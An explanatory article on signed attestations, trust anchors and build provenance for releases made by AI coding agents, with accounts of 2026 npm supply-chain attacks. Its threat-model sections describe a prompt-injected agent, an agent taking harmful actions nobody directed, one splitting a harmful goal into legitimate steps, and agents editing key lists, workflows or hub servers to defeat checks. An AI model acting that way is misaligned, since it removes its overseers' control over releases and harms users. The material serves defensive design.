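# Attestation and external trust anchors for releasing AI agent outputs into production systems

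## What it means to attest an agent's release

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something is true of a particular object or action, for example that a program passed its tests. Software publishers have signed their products since the 1990s, and the same technique can govern what an AI agent may put into use. An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step work with tools, such as editing code or calling services. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents from simpler uses of a language model by their repeated loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. A release happens when an agent's output takes effect in a live system, for example through a merge into shared code, a published package or a deployment. Attesting a release means giving signed statements about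 it to a verifier, which is the party or program that checks them before relying on them. The verifier bases its checks on trust anchors, which are keys or authorities that it accepts without further proof. A trust anchor is external when neither the agent nor the software running the agent can use or change the anchor.

Suppose a company's payment service charges some customers twice when a connection drops. A coding agent finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and asks to deploy the new build to the servers that handle real payments. In its request, the agent states that the tests pass, two engineers have approved the change, and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. All of this may be true, but a mistaken or manipulated agent could write the same message. The company needs evidence that originates with the test system, the reviewers and the scanner, in a form that the agent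 can pass on but cannot forge.

Requests of this kind have quickly become common. Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting acceptance) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. The figure counts proposals rather than lines of code, and GitHub considers it a minimum. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told US regulators that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution and that the number comes from internal records. Human review has not kept up everywhere. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*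 (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests in public repositories that were owned by an organisation or had at least ten stars, and found that 56 percent had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample was small, and the share varied widely between agents.

### From a digest to a signed statement

The company first needs a way to identify the build exactly. A file name or version number is not enough, because anyone with access can put different bytes under the same name. The company can instead use a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes themselves. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. Changing one character of the payment code produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A verifier that already knows the right digest can compute SHA-256 over the build it received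 and compare the two.

A digest alone does not show where the build came from. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) distinguishes integrity (the content has not changed) from authenticity (it came from the claimed publisher), and observes that a checksum covers only integrity. If an attacker replaces both the build and the digest published next to it, the two will still match.

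A digital signature supplies the missing link to a signer. The signer holds a key pair: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Writing *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *m* for the message, the scheme has two operations:

- Sign(*sk*, *m*) produces a signature *s*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) returns accept or reject.

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without *sk*, and changing a single bit of *m* invalidates the old signature. The message is often short, because signing the digest of a large build protects the whole build.

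Verify establishes that the holder of a certain private key signed, but it doesn't identify the holder. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to a named party, normally until a set date. Checking the certificate requires the authority's public key, which may need its own certificate, and so on up to a trust anchor. An organisation can instead keep its own list of accepted public keys. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) takes this approach but notes that if attackers can add their own keys to the list, the verifier cannot tell them from legitimate signers.

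The payment company can use these parts to replace the agent's message with attestations. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a very similar deployment. The agent declares that it wants to deploy to production, and a central service, the hub, returns a random identifier for that request and a list of the statements it requires. The agent then collects a signed statement from each of the test system, the code-review system and the security scanner, and hands all three to the hub. The three services are the attesters and the hub is the verifier. The agent only carries the statements, since it holds none of the private keys.

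The test system's statement in Salfeld-Nebgen's example has four fields and a signature over all of them together:

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the test pipeline | selects the public key for the check |
| Request identifier | int-7f3a | ties the statement to one request |
| Expiry | a date and time, to the second | limits how long the statement counts |
| Findings | tests passed; 94.2 percent coverage | the facts that the attester vouches for |

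Because one signature covers every field, the agent cannot reuse it with better findings or a later expiry. Signer and verifier must also agree on how to write the fields down. Putting the same four fields in a different order changes the bytes, so an honest statement would fail the check. Liu and Yu prevent this by sorting the fields into a fixed order before signing.

The example statement lacks a digest of the build. It ties a test result to a request, so the request has to identify the build. If the request is only "deploy to production", the agent could have one build tested and ship another, and every signature would still be valid. Liu and Yu's record, designed for agent outputs in general, includes a SHA-256 digest of the exact bytes released. In their design, the software that hosts the agent computes the digest, fills in the fields and signs the record, and the agent never has access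 to the key. A sound statement for the payment service would include both the build's digest and the request identifier.

Signing a statement is worthwhile only when it passes through a party that the verifier does not trust. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses no signatures because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements. Its monitor compares an agent's model, its tools and a digest of its standing instructions with approved values, all within a single process. In the payment example, signatures matter a great deal because the agent itself carries the evidence from attester to verifier.

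### What the verifier checks, and how it catches a replay

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub checks each statement's signature against the public key registered for its source. It also confirms that each statement's identifier matches the current request and that no statement is expired or missing. Only findings from statements that pass go forward to the decision, which defaults to refusal. Liu and Yu's verifier does similar checks and also recomputes the digest from the bytes it received. A verifier that mistakenly copies the digest from the agent's message has not verified the build.

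Suppose the company deployed a good build on Monday, and on Thursday the agent submits a new one that fails its tests. The signature on Monday's test statement remains valid for as long as the verifier accepts the test system's key, so the agent could try a replay, which means presenting an old, valid statement as though it were new. The request identifier prevents this because Thursday's request has a new identifier, Monday's statement contains the old one, and editing the statement would break its signature. The expiry also prevents it, since a statement valid for only a few minutes on Monday has expired by Thursday.

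A third defence is the nonce, a number used once. In Liu and Yu's design, the signer puts a fresh 128-bit nonce into every record. The verifier stores the nonces it has accepted and rejects any record that repeats one, even if the record has not yet expired. Salfeld-Nebgen's request identifier can serve the same purpose if the hub retires it once the deployment has run, but he does not list this step among his checks.

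Both the nonce and the identifier depend on what a particular verifier has stored. Liu and Yu's prototype shares no store between verifiers, so a verifier at one data centre could accept a record already used at another. Naming the intended verifier inside the signed statement prevents this. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) describes an optional audience field for this purpose. Any verifier that the field does not name must reject the statement, but a statement without the field remains valid at any verifier.

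Expiry also limits the problem of a check's result becoming outdated, which can happen without an attacker. The scanner may find nothing at noon, and two minutes later a researcher may publish a flaw in one of the payment service's libraries. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a short expiry limits the time between check and deployment but does not eliminate it. For facts that can change abruptly, he suggests a fresh check immediately before the action.

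The cryptography takes very little time. In a three-step agent workflow that Liu and Yu ran 1,000 times on a laptop, signing took 0.171 milliseconds per step on average, and verifying the three resulting records took 0.832 milliseconds. Collecting statements from several outside services is the larger burden, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends his scheme for high-stakes actions rather than routine ones.

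### Four questions behind one "verified" mark

A dashboard's green "verified" mark beside the payment build could refer to any of four different things: who signed the build, whether it is unchanged, whether the company permitted this deployment, or whether the deployment is right or safe.

When Verify accepts a signature, it shows that someone used the test system's private key. That identifies the test system as the signer only if the certificate or key list is correct and the key has stayed secret.

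If the signed statement contains the build's digest, the verifier can also tell whether the build has changed by recomputing the digest over the bytes about to be deployed and comparing the two. This check doesn't require trusting the network or storage in between.

A valid signature on the statement "this build came from the payment repository" does not authorise a release, because the statement grants no permission. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) therefore keeps authority and provenance in separate records. An authority attestation comes from someone entitled to delegate and specifies the action, the resource, the limits and the period. An execution or provenance attestation comes from a tool, a runtime or an observer and records what happened. To check authority, the verifier must establish that the issuer had the power to grant the permission. To check a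 record of events, it examines their order and their link to an earlier decision. Missing authority leads to denial or uncertainty, while a missing event is a gap in the record. A system that accepts an execution or provenance attestation where it needs an authority attestation will deploy builds that have a good history but no permission for release.

Salfeld-Nebgen's test, review and scan statements record findings of fact and do not themselves authorise a deployment. Permission comes from a rule that the company wrote in advance and the hub applies to the combined findings. The rule requires, among other things, at least two approvals and at least 80 percent test coverage. This is a legitimate way to authorise a deployment, but the signatures guarantee only the findings the rule is applied to.

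The signatures are no evidence that the change is right or safe. Liu and Yu state that their checks do not establish that content is safe or complies with policy; if an attacker steers the agent and the trusted host signs the result, the record accurately describes a harmful output. Suppose the agent's fix stops the double charges but also discards some refunds in foreign currencies. If no test covers such refunds, "tests passed" and "94.2 percent coverage" are both true. The signatures verify, the digest matches and the rule permits the deployment, but customers lose money. An attestation can carry somebody's judgement that a change is safe. The signature then shows who made the judgement, but the quality of the judgement depends on the reviewer or the test suite.

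### Who might defeat the check

Several kinds of adversary could try to get a bad change into the payment service, and they attack different parts of the scheme.

- An outsider who alters the output on its way to the live system, for instance on a mirror or in a cache, which Kalu and Davis assume may be insecure. Digests and signatures were invented for this adversary and deal with it well.
- A thief of credentials, who has obtained a genuine private key or a login that can trigger a signature. The cryptographic check passes, and the verifier has no reason to refuse until someone notices the theft and revokes the key.
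- A manipulated agent. An attacker plants instructions in a bug report or a web page, the agent reads them and acts on them (indirect prompt injection). Liu and Yu stress that this can happen after an authorisation check has already succeeded.
- An agent pursuing its own ends, with no attacker involved. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the company's warning that its models have misbehaved, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his hub would not stop an agent that divides a harmful goal into steps which are each legitimate.
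- A careless or dishonest operator, who writes the rule, maintains the key list and decides which actions need evidence in the first place. The hub enforces a bad rule as faithfully as a good one, and an action that nobody has put on the list goes through without any check.
- A compromised attester. If an intruder controls the test system, it will sign "tests passed" for any build at all. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the integrity of these services a foundational assumption, since the hub can verify only that a service signed a claim, never that the claim is true. Requiring several independent attesters means that the intruder must also obtain the other statements, but the test results themselves remain worthless.

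## Trust anchors the agent cannot control

Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment hub can check the test system's signature only because somebody registered the test system's public key with the hub beforehand. If the hub took the public key from the agent, the agent could generate its own key pair, sign "tests passed" and send the hub the signature with the matching public key. Certificates only lengthen the chain of verification, which must still end at a key the hub accepts without evidence. Because verification always ends in an assumption, the security of a release depends on who can change what the verifier assumes.

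### One chain, from a package back to its anchor

Suppose the payment company also publishes a library for its customers on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns. An agent wrote the new version, GitHub's build service built it, and the package carries a signed build record. A customer's verifier works backwards from the package:

1. It computes the package's digest and finds the same digest in the build record.
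2. It checks the record's signature against the public key in an accompanying certificate. The certificate ties that key to a repository and a workflow, which is a file of instructions for the build service.
3. It checks the certificate against the keys of Fulcio, the certificate authority of the open signing service Sigstore.
4. It finds Fulcio's root key in a list that came with the verifier's own software. Nothing further vouches for that key. The customer accepted it by installing the software.

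The signatures end there, but they depend on other assumptions. Fulcio issued the certificate because the build job presented a short-lived token, signed by GitHub, that named the repository and workflow. Fulcio does not observe the build itself, so it relies on GitHub's token-signing key as its own trust anchor. GitHub issued the token because that workflow was running in that repository, and what the workflow does depends on who can push code there. The customer's verifier checks none of this, so all four steps succeed even if an intruder wrote the workflow.

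### Who holds each kind of key

| Anchor | Who holds the private key | What a signature can vouch for | Who can change what the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key registered in advance | the attesting service, such as the test system | a statement by that service | administrators of the verifier's key list |
| Certificate authority | the authority | that a key belongs to a named party | the authority, and the supplier of the list of roots |
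| Identity provider for builds | the provider, such as GitHub | which repository and workflow is running | the provider, and whoever decides which repository counts |
| Hardware maker's root key | the maker of the chip or platform | which code a genuine device loaded | the maker, and whoever sets the expected code |
| Key on a person's device | the person | that the person approved | administrators who can enrol or reset devices |

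Keys registered in advance give the shortest chain and suit a closed group of known signers. Liu and Yu's verifier also checks that the key identifier on each record derives from the registered public key, so an attacker cannot attach a familiar identifier to a different key. The drawback is that someone must keep every signer enrolled with every verifier.

Certificate authorities remove most of that work. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of root certificates, so the verifier can check anyone with a certificate from one of those authorities. But it has to trust every authority on the list to check names honestly. An organisation can also act as the authority for its own agents. Under the *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, it publishes its verification keys in a file at a fixed address on its website. Anyone who can edit that file can add a key, so a company whose agents deploy its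 website may have given them the ability to change the trust anchor.

An identity provider issues a signed token that identifies a single run of a workflow. In trusted publishing, the package registry exchanges GitHub's token for a publishing credential that lasts minutes, so the project has no permanent password for an agent to steal. The registry still needs a rule for which repository and workflow may publish which package, and that rule is part of the trust anchor, along with GitHub's signing key.

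A hardware maker's key needs to be paired with an expected program fingerprint that the agent cannot change. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the user checks a device's signed report with the hardware platform's key, then compares the reported fingerprint of the loaded program with the fingerprint expected from its published source. If an agent could change the expected fingerprint, a genuine report about the wrong program would pass.

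npm offers a working example of keys held by people. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets an automated workflow submit a package version without publishing it. A maintainer must approve the release with a second factor, and npm refuses direct publication with the token even if the token's owner set it to skip that factor. An agent holding the token could not publish a bad version alone. But the token can still move the tags that decide which version users receive by default, so the agent might direct users back to an old version with a known flaw.

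The kind of second factor also matters. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) asks maintainers to use passkeys or other WebAuthn devices for new set-ups and to consider replacing one-time codes with them. These devices use a private key to sign a challenge from the website. An agent that can read a one-time code on the maintainer's computer can type it in, but it cannot copy a private key that never leaves a separate security key.

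### Four tests of whether an anchor is external

The same key can be external to one agent and within reach of another, depending on what access each has. An anchor is external to an agent only if the answer to all four of these questions is no:

- Can the agent sign with the key, or make another system sign for it?
- Can it edit the list of keys or identities that the verifier accepts?
- Can it alter the policy, including the workflow that decides when a release goes out?
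- Can it administer a machine that does any of these things?

Keeping a private key secret does not stop attackers from obtaining valid signatures. In May 2026, attackers planted code in a cache that was later loaded by a release job for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build records, the code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to obtain a certificate and publish 84 malicious packages with valid attestations. The attackers did not need GitHub's or Sigstore's private keys. GitHub has since restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change the shared cache. This closes one route into the release job, but an agent that legitimately runs commands inside the job could still try to steal the token.

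Lists of accepted identities are often easier for an agent to access than keys. Some npm tokens made for automation could change a package's trusted publishing settings without a second factor, so an agent with such a token could have named its own repository as the package's publisher. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that GitHub planned to remove this permission in early August 2026.

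Version 12 of npm also stopped running packages' install scripts unless the project has approved them. The approvals go into package.json, a file in the project's repository that coding agents routinely edit. An agent working in the repository can therefore add to the list, but a stranger who publishes a bad package cannot. A rival tool, pnpm, reads its new setting for registry credentials only from the environment or the global configuration, not from project files. A tampered repository then cannot redirect the credential to another host, although an agent that controls its own environment variables might.

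Trusted publishing can fail as an external trust anchor even though GitHub holds the signing key and npm holds the rule, because the workflow that the rule accepts is a file in the repository. On 9 September 2026, an attacker using a maintainer's account changed three lines of a package's release workflow so that any push to the main branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the security firm CloudSEK's finding that the malicious version remained the latest for more than 35 minutes and carried a valid build record naming the attacker's commit. In CloudSEK's account, push access was enough to publish. A coding agent that can push to such a main branch can therefore publish too, even if no one meant to let it.

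Protecting the main branch may not be enough. On 1 June 2026, an intruder used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches and published more than 30 Red Hat packages from them. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* notes that the attack never touched the main branch's protection. A policy meant to exclude the agent has to specify both the branch and the workflow, and the agent must not be able to change either.

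Administrative access can undo every other safeguard. If the payment company's hub runs on a server that the deploying agent maintains, the agent can swap a public key in the hub's list or replace the hub with a program that approves everything. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does not measure the host, whereas a full system would have to measure it and let a remote party check the result. An agent with no login on the hub's server may still be able to edit the server's configuration scripts, so anyone applying the tests also has to trace what those scripts can change.

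### Setting up, replacing and withdrawing anchors

A verifier must receive its first anchor through a channel that does not depend on that anchor. Usually the key ships with the software, or an administrator installs it and confirms its digest with the owner through a separate channel. Some systems accept the first key they receive and keep using it, which protects later connections but leaves the first one unprotected. The agent should not be involved in installing the first anchor, because an agent that installs the hub can also choose the hub's anchors.

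Keys eventually need replacing because people leave, devices fail and older keys have had more chances to leak. The *Agent Identity URI Scheme* lets an organisation publish several keys at once, each with a validity period, so that signers can move to a new key while verifiers still accept the old one. Verifiers store the list of keys and fetch it again when a check fails, so a statement signed with a new key fails at first but passes after the fetch.

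Under the same rule, a verifier is slow to drop a stolen key. The thief's signature passes the check against the stored list, so no failure prompts a fetch. Unless something else causes an update, the verifier keeps accepting the key until its validity period ends. Liu and Yu's verifier can revoke a key immediately, but only in its own list. Their prototype has no lasting way to spread the revocation to other verifiers and no production procedure for changing keys, so a company that discovered a theft would have to alert each partner itself. Short lifetimes limit the damage when such warnings fail to arrive. In 2025 GitHub limited the lifetime of npm tokens and scheduled all "classic" tokens to be revoked in mid-November.

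Replacing a root key is harder still, because there is no higher key to sign the replacement. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that Sigstore uses to distribute its root keys, solves this by dividing the root among several signers. A signed root file lists the accepted keys and sets a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign a new root file before a client accepts it. With five keys and a threshold of three, a thief needs three keys to forge a root file, and the project can lose two and still sign a new one.

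If each key had an independent 1 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least three of five would be

P = 10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, against one in 100 for a single key. Independence does most of the work in that figure. Five keys in one cloud account, or on five laptops that the same agent manages, could all fall together.

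Suppose a client trusts version 7 of the root file and the project needs to replace a stolen key. Under TUF, the change goes as follows:

1. The project writes version 8 with the new list of keys.
2. Enough holders of version 7 keys sign it to meet the old threshold, and enough holders of version 8 keys sign it to meet the new one. The old signatures carry the client's existing trust forward, and the new ones show that the incoming signers control their keys.
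3. The client checks both sets and confirms that the version number has risen by exactly one. It repeats the process for version 9 and onwards until it finds no newer file.
4. It refuses to continue if the latest root file has expired.

A TUF client that has been offline for years can catch up from whatever version of the root file it first received, provided the project kept the intermediate versions. TUF also separates duties, so the root keys can stay offline while an online key signs a short-lived file that identifies the current release information. An agent might reasonably run the service that renews this file, but it should hold none of the keys that approve software or change the root. If thieves obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF has no way to recover on its own, and users need to get a new trust anchor through another channel.

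### The npm flaw: a trusted name that could change owner

Projects that use trusted publishing don't have to rotate long-lived publishing tokens, but the rule linking a package to a repository can last for years. In October 2026 the security firm Bloom Security disclosed that npm had tied many of these rules to names that other people could claim. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* gives the fullest account.

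A maintainer who set up trusted publishing told npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file could publish the package. npm recorded the repository by its name, in the form owner/repository. GitHub also gives each repository and each owner a permanent number that survives renaming and transfer, and it includes both numbers in its signed tokens, but npm did not check them. An attack needed no stolen credential:

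1. The maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the linked repository, or renamed or deleted the owner's account, and the old name became free.
2. The attacker created a new repository under the old name and added a workflow file with the expected filename.
3. The attacker ran the workflow. GitHub signed a token with the old name and the new repository's numbers, all of it accurate.
4. npm compared only the name, found a match and issued a credential to publish the package.

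Bloom's researchers carried out the whole attack on one of their own packages, publishing from a second organisation's repository that had claimed the freed name. A malicious release made this way would have a valid build record listing the attacker's repository. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. From monitoring at dozens of organisations, the firm estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer.

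The number of exposed packages could have been higher. npm ignored the permanent numbers only until the linked repository had published its first version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) and Antipov's *1500 npm-пакетов можно было угнать, просто заняв старое имя на GitHub* (2026). Help Net Security does not mention this limit, and reports that GitHub did not say whether it had retroactively bound configurations that published before the change. GitHub also retires some names, including those of repositories with more than 100 clones in the week before the owner's account is renamed or deleted. Bloom's count already excluded such names. SecurityWeek describes a bypass of this protection, since fixed, in which an attacker changed a username and created the repository at almost the same moment.

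Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it on 9 June. GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages from Bloom. On 2 October GitHub announced that a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless it is used to publish successfully, which binds it to the repository's "immutable identity". The Hacker News reports that pointing a configuration at a different repository now requires a new trust relationship with its own 48-hour limit, while ordinary edits do not restart the limit. npm can still rely on a name alone, but only during those first 48 hours. Bloom says that npm's equivalent arrangement with GitLab, another code-hosting platform, has the same weakness.

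Golan Myers of Bloom told Help Net Security that it is unknown whether attackers used the flaw, and Antipov reports no confirmed attacks. Maintainers can list their configurations and delete any that point to a repository they have renamed or no longer control. After creating a replacement, they should publish promptly so that npm records the permanent number.

### Naming a permanent identity

An anchor must therefore identify its subject by something that nobody else can later acquire. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, already did this. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* explains that PyPI's trusted publishing system checks the owner's permanent ID number in GitHub's token, so a stranger who takes over an abandoned account name fails the check because their number is different.

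Adding a permanent number to a name can still leave it ambiguous if the verifier compares the result as plain text. In April 2026 GitHub briefly offered tokens that joined the two with a hyphen, so an organisation called octocat with the number 123456 became octocat-123456. Organisation names can also contain hyphens, so an attacker could register an organisation called octocat-123456, keep it on the old format, and obtain tokens with the same text. Once the real octocat switched formats and told its cloud provider to accept the new text, the provider could not have told the two apart. BoostSecurity tested the collision with its own organisations and reported it, and GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour later. GitHub eventually released a version that uses the @ sign, which organisation and repository names cannot contain. This version became the default for repositories created after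 15 July 2026, and older ones must opt in.

PyPI also helps users spot a change of identity by warning them when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version (Help Net Security, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, 2026), although an innocent move or renaming triggers the same warning. Neither that warning nor a permanent number would reliably catch the attacker who rewrote a release workflow in September, because that release came from the right repository.

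## Build provenance: how it works and how malicious releases passed it in 2026

Provenance is a signed record of where, from what source and by what process a build service made an artifact, such as a package. In four attacks on npm between May and September 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance. Each attack got past a different check or combination of checks. The provenance for the September release was accurate. It listed the right repository and the attacker's own commit, and npm accepted the package.

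### From an identity token to a signed statement

The payment company's library, which an agent wrote and GitHub builds, can again serve as the example. The new version gets its provenance in five steps:

1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol that also lets people log in to one website with an account at another. It contains the repository, the workflow, the branch and the commit, and GitHub signs it.
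2. Software in the job generates a new key pair and sends the public key, together with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, copies the workflow's details into a certificate for that public key and signs the certificate.
3. The job computes the package's digest, writes a statement about the build and signs it with the new private key. Nobody needs the private key after that.
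4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signing event and its time.
5. The job uploads the package and the statement to npm, where anyone can compare the two.

Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing, meaning that nobody has to store, protect or replace the key. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but people may install the package for years. A verifier can still accept the expired certificate if the log shows that the job signed during those ten minutes.

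The statement itself uses in-toto, an open format for signed claims about how software came into being. *Verified Builds* separates the two parts: *Verified Builds* describes the Sigstore signature as tying an artifact to an identity at a certain time, and the provenance as recording what built the artifact and from which source. For the payment library, the statement would hold roughly the following:

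| Field | Content | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the package's name and digest (npm uses SHA-512, a longer relative of SHA-256) | the digest it computes itself |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | the formats it can read |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service | its own list of accepted builders |
| Build type | a GitHub workflow | the build type it expects for this package |
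| External parameters | repository, workflow file and branch | the values it expects for this package |
| Resolved dependencies | the source commit and other inputs | optional further checks |

The subject ties the rest of the record to one exact file. The test system's statement in Salfeld-Nebgen's example lacked this binding.

### What a verifier checks

The format and the rules for checking it come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification starts with a list, configured by the verifier, of accepted builders and the highest security level to which it trusts each one. The package cannot influence this list. In SLSA's sample configuration, one builder claims level 3 but the verifier trusts it only to level 2.

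The verifier checks the signature on a package's provenance, compares the provenance's subject with the package's digest, confirms the predicate type and looks up the builder's level in a list. A builder missing from the list counts as level 1, the lowest level with any provenance.

So far the verifier knows only that an accepted builder made this file. It then compares the repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values it expects for that package name, and it should reject any parameter it does not recognise. SLSA describes three ways to arrive at the expected values:

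- The verifier accepts the first version it sees and raises an alert when a later version's provenance differs.
- The producer publishes the expected values through an authenticated channel, ideally one where no single person can change them.
- The source repository defines them. In the Go language, for instance, a package's name is the location of its repository, and the files there settle the rest.

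The last arrangement needs the least upkeep, but anyone who can write to the repository, which usually includes a coding agent, can also change the expectations the verifier checks it against.

The registry can run these checks when it receives a package, the user can run them when installing it, or a separate monitor can run them continuously and publish the results. If an intruder controls the registry, only checks run outside it help. According to SLSA, a monitor's alert has limited value unless a person or program acts on it.

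### Build levels

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit; easy to forge |
| 2 | a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | against changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | against tampering during the build |

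Levels 2 and 3 differ in what code inside the job can reach. When GitHub builds the payment library, the job runs the company's build script, which may run code from dozens of other packages. At level 2, this code can share a job with the software that requests the token and signs the statement. At level 3, the build cannot reach the signing process, so a malicious dependency can still compromise the library but cannot sign false statements about it.

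On GitHub, projects currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that builds and signs their releases, instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. If the payment company's agent also maintains that workflow, the company gains very little.

No level covers the quality of the source code or whether it is malicious. A package's level also does not apply to its dependencies, so a level 3 package can include a library with no provenance.

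### The attacks it stops

Provenance works well against an attacker who replaces a package after the build. The replacement has a different digest, so the original statement does not match it, and the attacker cannot get a new statement listing the payment company's repository without running a workflow there.

The SLSA specification lists real attacks of this type. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which Codecov's customers downloaded its product. A program called the Great Suspender was published from something other than its stated source code. A researcher showed that the operator of a package mirror could serve altered packages to its users. In each case, a user who compared the file with its provenance would have found a mismatch, or no provenance from the expected source. The same comparison exposes a package registered under a misleadingly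 familiar name, provided the user knows which repository the real package comes from.

All of these attackers were outside the source repository, as is the adversary that SLSA's verification guidance describes, who can start a build and publish to the registry but cannot write to the repository and has no insider access. That description excludes a thief with a maintainer's account and a coding agent with permission to push. In another case, a contractor pushed a malicious commit to SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project. The specification suggests two-person review for that case, since a correct build of the commit would have had correct provenance.

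### Trusted publishing is a separate decision

Provenance describes a build. Trusted publishing controls whether npm accepts a new version, by exchanging an identity token for a short-lived npm credential. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published in September 2025, limited publishing to three routes: trusted publishing, publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a second factor, and using tokens that last at most seven days.

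npm generates provenance automatically for packages that arrive this way, which makes it easy to confuse the two. They also share a weakness, since both rest on the identity of the workflow. Adventures in Nodeland objects that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to, and calls its main promise a risky illusion. The criticism is too broad if it covers stolen npm passwords, which trusted publishing does make unnecessary. It fits the four attacks of 2026 closely.

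### TanStack: a hijacked build

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes, so even a certificate valid for ten minutes gave them enough time. One of the packages had more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to the security firm Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malware stole credentials and used them to spread, eventually reaching more than 170 packages.

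The attackers reached the release job's cache through a workflow that ran code from strangers' proposed changes with the repository's privileges. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes TanStack as saying that "No npm tokens were stolen, and the npm publish workflow itself was not compromised". Both points are correct, since the workflow file was intact and the attackers used the job's temporary identity. TanStack therefore lost control of its releases even though it had no npm password to steal.

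The provenance listed GitHub's hosted service as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the usual release workflow on the main branch. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

Press reports described the packages as having "Build Level 3" provenance. The Hacker News traces the phrase to Ashish Kurmi of the build security firm StepSecurity. The SLSA project rejects the label. It replied that the signatures were valid, but that npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2 and the build service did not provide the isolation that level 3 requires. Level 3 requires the service to prevent a build from planting entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the service's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build, and the TanStack attack did all three.

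The correction matters in practice because the verifier assigns the level from its own list of builders, and a package cannot set its own level. A user who trusted npm's provenance only to level 2 and required level 3 would have refused the 84 malicious versions, but also every genuine TanStack release. The stricter rule therefore helps only after a project moves to a better-isolated builder.

According to SLSA's reply, the isolated builder required at level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but the misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can use the same mistake to steal other credentials. Once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the attestation can fix the problem, because the attestation correctly describes a build that the producer did not intend.

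Both runs that published malicious versions failed, because a test step found a problem after the stolen token had already been used to publish them. That failure was a clue outside the provenance, and ordinary verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, though an attacker with more control over the job could let it finish normally.

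Independent rebuilding, which means building the same source on separate machines with a separate cache, would have worked better here. TanStack's malware was never in the source, so a clean rebuild would have lacked it. If the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes, comparing the rebuilt package with the published one reveals the difference.

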